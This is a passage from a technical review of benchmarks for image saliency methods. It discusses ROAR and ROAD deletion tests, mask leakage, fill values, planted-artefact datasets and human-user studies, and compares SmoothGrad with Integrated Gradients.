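| Edge filter that ignores the network | 69.6 | 44.3 |
| Gradient | 78.4 | 56.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 80.9 | 60.3 |
| Signed SmoothGrad | 83.1 | 65.0 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 8.3 | 12.4 |
| VarGrad | 15.7 | 9.2 |

The gradient and Integrated Gradients did worse than random order, and signed SmoothGrad did worse still. Deleting nine tenths of each bird photograph in SmoothGrad's order lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages squared gradients, did much better. On ImageNet, deleting pixels in its order reduced accuracy to 11.1%, compared with 63.5% for random order.

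### What retraining measures

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR tests a retrained network rather than the one the map explains. Suppose a classifier recognises boats only by the water around them, so a faithful map highlights the water. After the water is deleted, the new network learns to recognise the boats themselves. Its accuracy stays high, so the faithful map gets a bad score.

The paper's own demonstration has this problem. To show why retraining is necessary, Hooker and colleagues generated data with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information about the class. They deleted the inputs in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Accuracy fell fairly quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it stayed level until all 12 were gone. They concluded that only retraining had exposed the bad ranking.

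But the original model did use those 12 inputs. In the formula that generated the data, all 16 inputs share a common noise term with ten times the coefficient of the signal:

$$\mathbf x = \frac{\mathbf a z}{10} + \mathbf d\,\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol\epsilon}{10}$$

Here $z$ determines the class, $\eta$ is the shared noise, and $\mathbf a$ is zero for the 12 uninformative inputs. The experiment used a least-squares model, which generally gives those inputs non-zero weights because they help it to subtract $\eta$. They are suppressor variables, like the background pixel that corrects for lighting. Deleting them damages the original model's answers because it relied on them to remove the noise. A retrained model can cancel the noise with the four remaining inputs, so its accuracy doesn't fall. Both results were correct, since the test without retraining measured what the model used and ROAR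 measured where the data held information on the class.

### Why signed SmoothGrad did so badly

ROAR ranks pixels by their signed values, so pixels with strongly negative values come last, after those with values near zero. If four pixels have gradients of 3, 0.1, −0.1 and −3, the test deletes them in that order, although the network is as sensitive to the last as to the first. After 90% deletion, the pixels with the most negative values remain.

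Hooker and colleagues also ran the opposite test, keeping the top-ranked pixels and deleting the rest before retraining. Comparing the two tests supports this explanation. The table gives the accuracy when only a tenth of the pixels remain.

| Ranking | Food-101, top tenth kept | Food-101, bottom tenth kept | Birdsnap, top tenth kept | Birdsnap, bottom tenth kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 68.1 | 68.4 | 37.2 | 38.1 |
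| Integrated Gradients | 82.4 | 80.9 | 62.6 | 60.3 |
| Signed SmoothGrad | 83.3 | 83.1 | 64.6 | 65.0 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 73.1 | 8.3 | 55.3 | 12.4 |

For signed SmoothGrad, keeping the most positive tenth of pixels gives almost the same accuracy as keeping the most negative tenth, and both are far above random. Pixels at both ends of the ranking therefore help identify the picture. The method's bad ROAR score comes at least partly from a sorting rule that leaves the pixels at one end in place.

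The order of the methods also reverses when the test keeps the top tenth, with signed SmoothGrad doing best of the four and SmoothGrad-Squared about ten points behind. Hooker and colleagues gave the keeping test little weight because most methods scored within a narrow range. Many of the results do fall within a narrow range, but on Birdsnap, accuracies with the top tenth kept run from 37% to 65%.

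When Hooker and colleagues removed the sign by squaring the values of single maps, without averaging over noisy copies, the gradient and Integrated Gradients rose only slightly above random order. Most of the gain of SmoothGrad-Squared therefore needs both the squaring and the averaging. The experiment did not include taking the absolute value of a signed SmoothGrad map after averaging, which is how most people display SmoothGrad maps.

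Given these results, it matters which version a benchmark used, especially since the public SmoothGrad code squares the gradients by default. Srinivas and Fleuret tested ordinary SmoothGrad when they deleted the lowest-ranked pixels, but SmoothGrad-Squared in their ROAR experiment.

They also found that the right treatment of signs depends on the task. Their own method, FullGrad, did best on photographs when it discarded the signs. That version did poorly at turning a handwritten 8 into a 3 by deleting pixels, where keeping the signs helped because the map has to separate evidence for the 8 from evidence for the 3.

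### Leakage through the mask

A retrained network can also learn from the shape of the deleted area, called the mask. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. With a good map, the test deletes the object, but this leaves a gap on the same side, and the retrained network can use the gap to answer correctly. Accuracy stays high, so the good map gets a bad score.

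Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, described this using mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If $C$ is the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the damaged picture, then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x')$$

The left side is the information about the class in the damaged picture, which limits the accuracy of a retrained network. The first term on the right is the information the surviving pixel values add once the mask is known, and the second is the information in the mask alone. The last term, which is subtracted, is the information the mask would add for someone who already had the damaged picture. If every deleted pixel has the same colour, anyone can reconstruct the mask from the picture, so the last term is zero and the mask's contribution is not reduced.

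A network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, reached almost 80% accuracy using only the masks from SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients, with no pixel values. A network trained on the full pictures got about 85%. The masks can reveal this much partly because, in the usual procedure, the map explains the class that the original network predicted, so its shape can pass that prediction on to the new network.

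For the same maps, with a fixed fill colour and retraining, deleting the top 30% of pixels did not lower accuracy any further than deleting the top 10%. Accuracy was 75.6% after deleting 30% and 74.9% after deleting 10%.

### A less revealing fill

Rong and colleagues replace the fixed colour with an estimate from the surrounding pixels. Each deleted pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. When a neighbour is missing too, its value becomes another unknown in a system of linear equations. They add a little random noise to keep a network from recognising the interpolation. Their test, called ROAD for "remove and debias", uses this fill without retraining the network.

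Changing the fill reversed some of the results. Rong and colleagues tested Integrated Gradients alone and in three noise-averaged versions: signed, squared and variance. With the fixed colour and retraining, the signed version ranked worst when the test deleted the most important pixels first, and best when it deleted the least important pixels first. With the interpolated fill, the signed version ranked best in both orders and plain Integrated Gradients ranked second. These results show that averaging over noisy copies can help Integrated Gradients, but not that SmoothGrad beats it, because the experiments didn't include SmoothGrad applied to the plain gradient.

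Rong and colleagues also calculated the correlation between the two deletion orders' rankings of eight methods. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Fill | CIFAR-10, retrained | CIFAR-10, not retrained | Food-101, retrained | Food-101, not retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed colour | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.26 | 0.32 |
| Interpolated | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.26 | −0.03 |
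| Generated by a neural network | 0.32 | −0.07 | 0.32 | −0.44 |

On CIFAR-10, the improvement from −0.01 to 0.61 is large. Interpolation also made retraining almost unnecessary there, since the rankings with and without retraining had correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 in the two removal orders. Without retraining, testing one method took 33 seconds instead of more than an hour.

The results on Food-101, whose pictures are much larger, are less encouraging. Rong and colleagues recommend using the interpolated fill without retraining, but with that combination the two orders did not agree at all. They point out that the methods' accuracies were often so close that small differences changed the ranking. They add that perfect agreement may not be desirable, because a method can be better at finding unimportant pixels than important ones.

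The last row of the table casts some doubt on leakage as the main cause of the disagreement. On CIFAR-10, the generated fill was the hardest of the three to detect, so it should have leaked the least, yet the two orders agreed less than they did with interpolation. One possible reason is that the generator sometimes invents details, such as new markings on a dog's coat, which may influence the classifier.

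### Blurring a finished map

Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a simpler way to improve a saliency map's score, which was to blur the finished map without using the network or the picture again. They tested nine kinds of map on three datasets at three deletion levels, and blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of the 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. Replacing each value with the largest value in the 3 by 3 square around it worked nearly as well.

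Processing a map in this way uses only the map itself, so by the data processing inequality it can't add information about the network. An improved score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a map is more informative.

Song and colleagues prove this with a two-pixel image in which each pixel is randomly black or white and the class is the colour of the first. The original map points to the first pixel for some models and to the second for others, so it reveals something about the model. A replacement map that always points to the first pixel gets the best possible ROAR score, because deleting that pixel destroys all information about the class, but this map is identical for every model.

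The likely reason that blurring helps is that it makes the deleted pixels clump together. A network can usually guess an isolated missing pixel from its neighbours, but not the middle of a large hole. Song and colleagues compared deleting random pixels with deleting one random rectangle of the same total area, using CUB-200, another collection of bird photographs. These are the accuracies after retraining:

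| Share deleted | Random pixels | Random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Neither choice uses any knowledge of the network. ROAD's interpolated fill doesn't solve this, because interpolation restores scattered pixels well but large holes badly. Across the methods, the smoothness of the maps alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels deleted.

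Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad both seemed to delete whole objects, while the other methods' deletions were spread more widely over the picture. Their random control deleted scattered pixels, which a method that deletes compact areas can easily outperform. On Birdsnap, accuracy was 33.0% after SmoothGrad-Squared deleted 50% of the pixels and 12.4% after it deleted 90%. With the random rectangles on CUB-200, accuracy was 28.2% and 5.3%. The datasets and training differ, so this isn't a direct comparison, but it suggests that much of the advantage over random pixels could come from the shape of the deleted area.

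Blurring could still make the ranking more accurate by cancelling some of the error in individual pixel values, just as averaging ten readings from a poor thermometer gives a better estimate of the temperature without adding information. The data processing inequality doesn't rule this out, so some of the improvement may be deserved. This defence doesn't apply to the random rectangles, which contain no estimate to improve.

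Song and colleagues don't want researchers to abandon ROAR. They recommend reporting the smoothness of each map alongside its score.

### The fill value can decide the winner

*Back to the Baseline* compared saliency methods by deletion on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The methods' ranking depended heavily on which of the eleven fills replaced the deleted pixels. The ranking was just as unstable across nine fills on a vision transformer, a network that divides the picture into patches and relates them to each other.

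The paper proves that this happens even when the classifier is just a weighted sum of pixels. Suppose the score is $A + 3B$, with $A = 0.9$ and $B = 0.2$, so the score starts at 1.5. The gradient and SmoothGrad give the weights, 1 and 3, and rank $B$ first. Integrated Gradients with a black reference gives the contributions, 0.9 and 0.6, and ranks $A$ first.

If the test deletes a pixel by making it black, deleting $A$ first leaves a score of 0.6 and deleting $B$ first leaves 0.9, so Integrated Gradients does better because it ranks $A$ first. If the test instead darkens each chosen pixel by 0.1, starting with $A$ leaves 1.4 and starting with $B$ leaves 1.2, so SmoothGrad does better because it ranks $B$ first. Neither map is wrong about the model. Blacking out a pixel removes its contribution, so that test suits a method that measures contributions. Darkening each chosen pixel by the same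 amount tests sensitivity.

In the paper's version of the second case, the test adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each chosen pixel. The proof has a sign error, because this noise raises the pixel's value by 0.5 on average, which raises the score if the weight is positive. The paper says to start with the largest weight, but the test should start with the smallest to keep the total lowest. The main point still holds, because the best order depends only on the weights when the test adds noise, and on the weights times the pixel values when it replaces pixels with black.

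If the model is a weighted sum, replacing pixel $i$ with the value $c$ lowers the score by $w_i(x_i - c)$, which is exactly the attribution that Integrated Gradients gives with $c$ as its reference value. The best reference image for a deletion test is then the one made of the test's own replacement values. Deep networks are not weighted sums, but the same tendency may explain why a blurred reference did well when *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* deleted pixels by blurring them. It also suggests that ROAR put Integrated Gradients at a disadvantage, because ROAR replaced pixels with the average colour while Integrated Gradients used a black reference. With that reference, a black pixel on a killer whale gets zero attribution, however much information is lost when the test replaces it.

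Insertion looked more stable on the ResNet, but its rankings were less stable on the transformer. *Back to the Baseline* also gives a reason to distrust the ResNet result. An insertion test starts with a picture made entirely of fill. The paper measured how far each intermediate picture was from the training pictures in the network's representation, and found that about 80% of the insertion score came from pictures that were far away. Insertion may therefore mostly measure how quickly adding pixels in a map's order brings the picture close to the training pictures.

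*Back to the Baseline* subtracted the deletion score from the insertion score for 12 methods and ten fills, and the ranking of the methods still changed with the fill. Kim and colleagues compared reference images and paths using DiffID, which is also the difference between insertion and deletion scores, so their rankings may depend on the fill too.

### Can a better fill solve the problem?

A good fill should remove information while keeping the picture similar to the training data, but *Back to the Baseline* found that the fills that removed the most information also took the pictures furthest from that data. Some fills were also not neutral inputs, since the ResNet often confidently assigned a class to pictures made only of fill.

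Realistic generated fills have a different weakness, which is that they can restore the evidence the test deleted. Suppose a network labels a husky by the snow behind it. The map correctly highlights the snow and the test deletes it, but the generator fills the gap with more snow because that fits the surroundings. The network's score hardly changes, so the correct map does badly on the test. In another of the paper's examples, a scattered mask and a compact one led to nearly the same reconstructed picture, so the test could not have distinguished the two maps.

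The paper proposes filling the deleted pixels from an image optimised separately for each network so that the last layer before the class scores receives only zeros. This gave a better trade-off than the standard fills. But the optimisation may not find the best such image, and the fill looks very different between networks, which makes their scores harder to compare.

In *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) found that every method they tested on three sets of small images, including SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, did worse than random under both ROAR and ROAD. Instead of deleting pixels, their own test subtracts the saliency map from the image, uses an image generator to make the result look realistic again, and then retrains the classifier. The gradient and SmoothGrad did best on this test.

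That result is weak evidence against Integrated Gradients. The gradient gives the direction in which the score changes fastest, so moving the picture against it is a natural way to lower the score. The values in an Integrated Gradients map are amounts of score, and there is no similar reason to subtract them from pixel values. With a black reference, Integrated Gradients also gives black pixels a value of zero, so this test never changes them. Park and colleagues checked their test on tabular data against the features of simple models such as logistic regression, whose weights, like gradients, are sensitivities. They accept that deleting pixels is reasonable if the aim is to rank individual pixels.

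### Which scores survive

A leaking mask gives the retrained network extra information, so it can raise accuracy but not lower it. The high accuracies of signed SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients in ROAR may therefore come from the mask rather than from the methods choosing unimportant pixels. On Food-101, deleting the pixels SmoothGrad-Squared ranked highest reduced the retrained network's accuracy to 8.3% despite any help from the mask, so those pixels must have held almost all the usable information about the dish. This is good evidence that SmoothGrad-Squared covers the informative part of a photograph, but weaker evidence that the original network relied on that part, since deleting random rectangles also destroys most of the information.

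The tests do not consistently favor either signed SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients was ahead when Hooker and colleagues deleted the top-ranked pixels, and SmoothGrad was ahead when they kept them. The 2026 insertion tests by Martino and Tschiatschek and by Myana and colleagues also gave conflicting results about which method is better. There is less evidence for vision transformers, because none of the ROAR, ROAD or blurring experiments described here used one.

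A fairer comparison on a single network would treat signs the same way in both maps and blur both maps equally. It would use several fills, matching the Integrated Gradients reference image to each one, and report both deletion orders. It would also include random rectangles as a control, because if a map does no better than random rectangles, the test gives no evidence that the map reflects anything about the network.

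## Tests with planted answers and with human viewers

Smilkov and colleagues compared saliency maps by eye in 2017 because there were no correct answers to measure against. They wanted maps that highlight the object rather than the background, and that change with the class. In a picture of a monkey and a spoon, for example, the map for "monkey" should highlight the monkey. By this standard, SmoothGrad's maps were consistently more coherent than those of Integrated Gradients or the plain gradient in their sample of 200 images. SmoothGrad also seemed better at separating two objects in one picture.

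SmoothGrad's inventors made these judgements themselves, and they assumed that a good map highlights the object. That assumption holds only if the network uses the object.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes a test on handwritten digits, altered so that the brightness of a patch in the top left corner reveals the answer, from black for 0 to white for 9. A network trained on these pictures was over 99% accurate, and removing the patch from the test pictures confirmed that the network relied heavily on the patch. An edge detector with some blurring, which ignores the network, drew a neat outline of the digit, while Expected Gradients highlighted the corner. Anyone who didn't know about the patch would probably prefer the edge detector's map.

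Integrated Gradients with a black reference image would also miss the patch in pictures of a 0, where the patch is black.

### Objects pasted into scenes

Researchers who build the data themselves can know which pixels a network needs. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks into photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Their benchmark, BAM, has 100,000 pictures covering every combination of ten objects and ten scenes. They trained one ResNet-50 to name the object and another to name the scene. Removing the objects reduced the object classifier's accuracy from 91.1% to 9.7%, about the level of guessing, and slightly raised the scene classifier's accuracy. A pasted dog therefore matters much more to the object classifier than to the scene classifier.

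BAM has three measures:

- Model contrast is the difference between the attribution that objects get in the object classifier and in the scene classifier.
- Input dependence is the share of pictures in which the scene classifier's map gives a pasted object less attribution than the scenery it covers.
- Input independence uses a dog whose pixels the researchers adjusted until adding it barely changed the network's output. It is the share of pictures in which the dog changes that region's attribution by less than 10%.

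SmoothGrad did better than Integrated Gradients on model contrast, behind only Grad-CAM and a method that scores concepts instead of pixels. On input dependence, Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did best, so averaging over noisy copies of the image didn't help. On input independence, most methods other than Grad-CAM and the plain gradient gave the dog much more attribution than the scenery in over 80% of the pictures, and the dog was clearly visible in the Integrated Gradients maps.

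The last test may be unfair to Integrated Gradients, because Yang and Kim kept only positive attributions. If some of the dog's pixels raise the score by a total of 5 and others lower it by 5, the dog has no net effect on the score. A map of positive values shows only the 5, so the method could fail the test even if every attribution were correct.

### Photographs with a planted artefact

Yang and Kim also trained scene classifiers on data in which a dog appeared in only some of the scenes, so the dog was a clue to the answer. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, object that a network can ignore such a clue if it can identify the scene from the scenery alone. They found a similar problem in the dog and bird pictures from *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, where a trained network was accurate when shown only the animal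 or only the background.

They made the original photographs useless for the task by using pictures of two similar bird species and assigning the labels at random. They then added an artefact to one class: a watermark, a blurred margin, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colour or a stripe of noise. Any network with high accuracy on this data must use the artefact, so a good map should put nearly all its attribution in the area where the artefact can appear.

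The experiment involved training 100 networks, 70 of which were more than 95% accurate. No method passed consistently. The best was a version of SHAP that, like Expected Gradients, averages over many reference images. It put 69% of its attribution in areas that made up 40% of the picture on average. SmoothGrad, with 15% noise and 50 copies, did worse than SHAP. Integrated Gradients wasn't tested.

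The maps often showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence. This matters because a missing watermark can be the reason a network labels a picture "negative". Making the artefacts more visible didn't consistently help, except for SHAP with watermarks.

The test assumes that any attribution outside the artefact's area is misleading, which isn't always true. A network may detect a darkened centre by comparing it with the edges. A faithful map should then highlight the edges too, even though they carry no information about the label on their own, like the background pixel that corrects for lighting. The watermark results avoid most of this problem, since a network can recognise text without using the rest of the picture.

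### Deleting one part at a time

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) used computer-drawn birds of 50 invented species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. The software can remove a part, such as the beak, without changing the rest of the scene. The training pictures include birds with missing parts, so such birds are not new to the network. The researchers removed each part in turn, measured how much the logit fell, and compared this with the attribution on that part.

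These are the scores for Integrated Gradients. The experiment didn't include SmoothGrad.

| Network | Overall score | Rank correlation with the parts' true importance |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.85 | 0.34 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | 0.82 | 0.30 |

The overall score, which has a maximum of 1, also covers whether a map finds the relevant parts and whether it changes with the class. Integrated Gradients had the best average of the methods that work on any network. But the low correlations show that it was much better at finding the relevant parts than at ranking them.

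The same three researchers, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, adapted the idea to ImageNet photographs in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024). They divided each photograph into 16 patches, replaced one patch at a time with a fixed fill, and calculated the rank correlation between the drop in the logit and the total attribution in each patch. Before the test, they fine-tuned the network on pictures, half of which had one random patch missing. The deleted patches depend on neither the class nor the saliency map, so the mask can't reveal the class as it can in ROAR, and the same network can be used to test every method.

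The table compares this test with two others that the researchers ran on a ResNet-50. Higher is better in every column. No correlation would give 0 in the first column and 0.5 in the last.

| Method | One patch deleted | Progressive deletion | One bird part deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, zero reference | 0.196 | 0.162 | 0.587 |
| Integrated Gradients, uniform noise reference | 0.255 | 0.198 | 0.562 |
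| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.049 | 0.224 | 0.479 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.075 | 0.395 | 0.519 |
| Gradient times input | 0.070 | 0.124 | 0.545 |
| Gradient times input with SmoothGrad | −0.005 | 0.188 | 0.480 |

Averaging over noisy copies made Integrated Gradients much worse when the test deleted one patch, but better when it deleted progressively more of the picture. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the sign of an attribution matters more for small deletions and its size for large ones. The shape of the deleted area may also matter. Progressive deletion favours maps whose top-ranked pixels clump together, as Song and colleagues showed by blurring finished maps. Clumping gives no such advantage when every method scores the same 16 patches.

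This is fairly strong evidence against adding SmoothGrad to Integrated Gradients. It is weaker evidence about plain SmoothGrad, because the researchers didn't test it, and a test of contributions wouldn't suit it anyway.

The test is much less sensitive to the fill value than ordinary removal tests. Changing the fill from zeros to random noise produced a ranking of the methods that correlated at 0.99 with the original, and changing it to a blurred image produced one that correlated at 0.96. The uniform noise reference scored better than the zero reference even though the test filled the patches with zeros. If the network were a weighted sum, the reference that matched the fill would have scored best.

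Hesse and colleagues also found that attributions of logits did better than attributions of probabilities for almost every method. Kim and colleagues found the opposite when they measured DiffID. This is probably because Hesse and colleagues measured falls in the logit and Kim and colleagues measured changes in confidence, so attributions did better when they explained the same score that the test measured.

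Most scores were lower for the vision transformer than for ResNet-50. The two best methods for the vision transformer were Integrated Gradients with uniform noise and a method designed for transformers.

Even the best of these scores, 0.255, is low. Much higher scores are possible, since BagNet-33, a network that classifies small patches separately and combines the results, scored 0.797 with its built-in explanation. But deleting a single patch can't reveal evidence that appears twice, such as the bicycle's two wheels in the earlier example.

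The fine-tuning also slightly changes the network being explained. The probabilities that the original and fine-tuned ResNet-50 gave to the correct class differed by 0.049 on average, compared with 0.133 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16.

### Grids of photographs

In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) arranged four ImageNet photographs of different classes in a square. They computed an attribution map for one class and measured how much of the positive attribution fell on the photograph of that class. An even spread would give 25%. Integrated Gradients did hardly better than this when applied to the input pixels. It did about as well as Grad-CAM when applied to the network's last spatial layer, where Grad-CAM is normally used. Part of Grad-CAM's usual advantage may therefore come from having less of the network to explain.

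Blurring the finished Integrated Gradients map helped greatly. With a wide enough blur, the map of the input pixels located the right photograph better than Grad-CAM did. This suggests that Integrated Gradients gives useful totals for large areas even when its values for individual pixels are noisy. The correct area in this test is a large square, so losing fine detail does little harm.

This test can also mark a correct map as wrong. If the grid contains two breeds of dog, fur in one photograph may raise the score for the breed in the other. Rao and colleagues therefore altered the network so that each class score could depend on only one photograph. Integrated Gradients then scored almost perfectly, because the gradient for a disconnected pixel is zero. Grad-CAM did worse when the same class appeared twice, since it highlighted both photographs although only one could affect the score.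 Testing on the altered network catches attributions to pixels that can't affect the score, but it can't show whether a method ranks the pixels within a photograph correctly.

The main comparison didn't include SmoothGrad. *How to Probe* (2025), which also used grids, included Integrated Gradients but not SmoothGrad. It found that how researchers train a network's final classification layer strongly affects the quality of the explanations, so a method's score on one network may not hold for another with the same architecture.

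A related test, the pointing game, checks whether the brightest pixel lies on an object that people have marked. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes it as a measure of plausibility, since it compares the map with human annotations rather than with the network's behaviour. *Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution* (2021) applied it to both methods, using videos rather than images. SmoothGrad scored higher in three of four combinations of dataset and network. On the human-action dataset, it scored 42.3% and 39.6% on the two networks, against 40.9% and 33.2% for Integrated Gradients. On the object dataset, both methods scored between 5% and 8%.

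The pointing game can also favor coarse maps. In a map made of large blocks, thousands of pixels can share the highest value, and a common version of the test counts a hit if any of them lies on the object. *Playing the network backward* (2026) removed this advantage by averaging every map over squares of 16 by 16 pixels. The leading methods' scores were then closer. On a vision transformer, the best were two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes credit back through the network one layer at a time.

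### From planted answers to ordinary photographs

Yang and Kim accept that a method that does well on their test images may still produce incorrect maps for real photographs. They argue that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones too. This is reasonable for images with pasted dogs, but planted tasks aren't always easier than real ones. Few ordinary photographs require a network to rely entirely on a faint stripe or a missing watermark, and a method that misses these might still highlight a boat correctly.

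*FunnyBirds* recommends using its drawings alongside tests on natural images. *AttributionLab* (2023), which uses fully synthetic data, similarly argues for using such tests to examine methods under controlled conditions before applying them to real tasks.

The 2024 experiments used both the drawn birds and ImageNet photographs, so they partly show how well results from planted tests carry over to photographs. Adding SmoothGrad to Integrated Gradients lowered the score on both when the test deleted one part or patch at a time. But the zero reference did better on the birds, while the uniform noise reference did better on the photographs. A planted test may therefore reveal a general weakness without showing which reference image to use for photographs.

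### Many measures at once

Some researchers have run many tests rather than rely on one. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) introduced LATEC, a benchmark with 20 measures of faithfulness, robustness (how stable the map is) and complexity (how concise it is). The measures often conflicted, but Expected Gradients did best overall.

Conflicts are unsurprising because improving one of these properties can worsen another. Blurring a map, for example, can make it more stable but less concise. An overall ranking therefore depends on the weight chosen for each property.

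*On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) compared eight methods on six network architectures and four datasets, deleting either the most or the least important pixels first. The methods' rankings often changed with the setting, but they were very consistent between training stages of the same network. Earlier tests designed to give more consistent rankings did no better than the basic ones across this wider range of networks and datasets. A ranking from one ResNet therefore doesn't reliably predict the ranking on a different type of network.

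### Stability and infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed two widely used measures. The first, max-sensitivity, is the largest change in the map $\Phi$ when the image moves by at most a distance $r$:

$$\max_{\lVert y-x\rVert \le r} \lVert \Phi(y)-\Phi(x)\rVert$$

SmoothGrad tends to do well on measures like this because it averages over a neighbourhood. Myana and colleagues found its maps much more stable than those of Integrated Gradients.

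In the earlier example of $\min(x_1,x_2)$, an invisible change moves all of Integrated Gradients' credit from $x_1$ to $x_2$. With 10% noise, the same change lowers SmoothGrad's value for $x_1$ only from 0.53 to 0.47.

But for the score that levels off at $x=1$, Integrated Gradients is very stable. Moving $x$ from 1.005 to 0.995 changes its attribution by 0.005 and SmoothGrad's slope by 0.04, while the plain gradient jumps from 0 to 1. These values have different units, so a benchmark has to rescale the maps before comparing them, and the choice of scale can affect the result.

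The second measure, infidelity, checks whether a map predicts how the score changes. It subtracts a random disturbance $I$ from the image and compares the map's prediction with the actual fall in the score:

$$\mathbb E_I\Big[\big(I^T\Phi - (S(x)-S(x-I))\big)^2\Big]$$

Lower values are better. The formula requires $\Phi$ to give score per unit of pixel value, so Integrated Gradients must omit its multiplication by the difference between the image and the reference image.

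The choice of disturbance can decide the winner. Suppose $I$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Minimising infidelity is then a least-squares problem, and its solution is

$$\Phi = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb E\big[I\,(S(x)-S(x-I))\big] = \mathbb E\big[\nabla S(x+\varepsilon)\big]$$

where $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation. The second step is Stein's lemma again. The right-hand side is signed SmoothGrad, so no other map can have a lower infidelity for this kind of disturbance.

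If $I$ is instead always the difference between the image and the reference image, Integrated Gradients predicts the fall in the score exactly, by completeness, so its infidelity is zero. A benchmark therefore favours SmoothGrad if it uses Gaussian noise and Integrated Gradients if it replaces the whole image with the reference. Neither result would show that one method is generally more faithful.

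### Can people use the maps?

Hesse and colleagues point out that people can't directly judge whether an explanation of a complex network is correct. But researchers can test whether a map helps people with a task, such as spotting a classifier's mistakes.

In *The Effectiveness of Feature Attribution Methods and Its Correlation with Automatic Evaluation Scores*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked people to decide whether a classifier had labelled pictures correctly. Saliency maps helped no more than showing people similar training images. On the harder task of identifying dog breeds, people who saw the maps did worse than the classifier alone. Scores on automatic tests also poorly predicted how much a map helped. The maps came from Grad-CAM and a perturbation method, so the study doesn't directly test SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients.

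Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) included both methods in experiments with 1,150 participants, reported in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. People studied a classifier's predictions along with saliency maps, then tried to predict its answers for new pictures. This is a better test than asking which map looks best, because an attractive map that misrepresents the classifier shouldn't help people predict its answers.

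The maps' usefulness varied widely between tasks. They could help people notice that a classifier was telling huskies from wolves by the background, but they did not help people predict when a classifier would make mistakes on ImageNet, a task closer to the problem an engineer usually faces.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, people assessed dog-breed classifiers, some of them defective, using maps from the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. They failed to identify the defective ones from the maps and relied mainly on the predicted labels.
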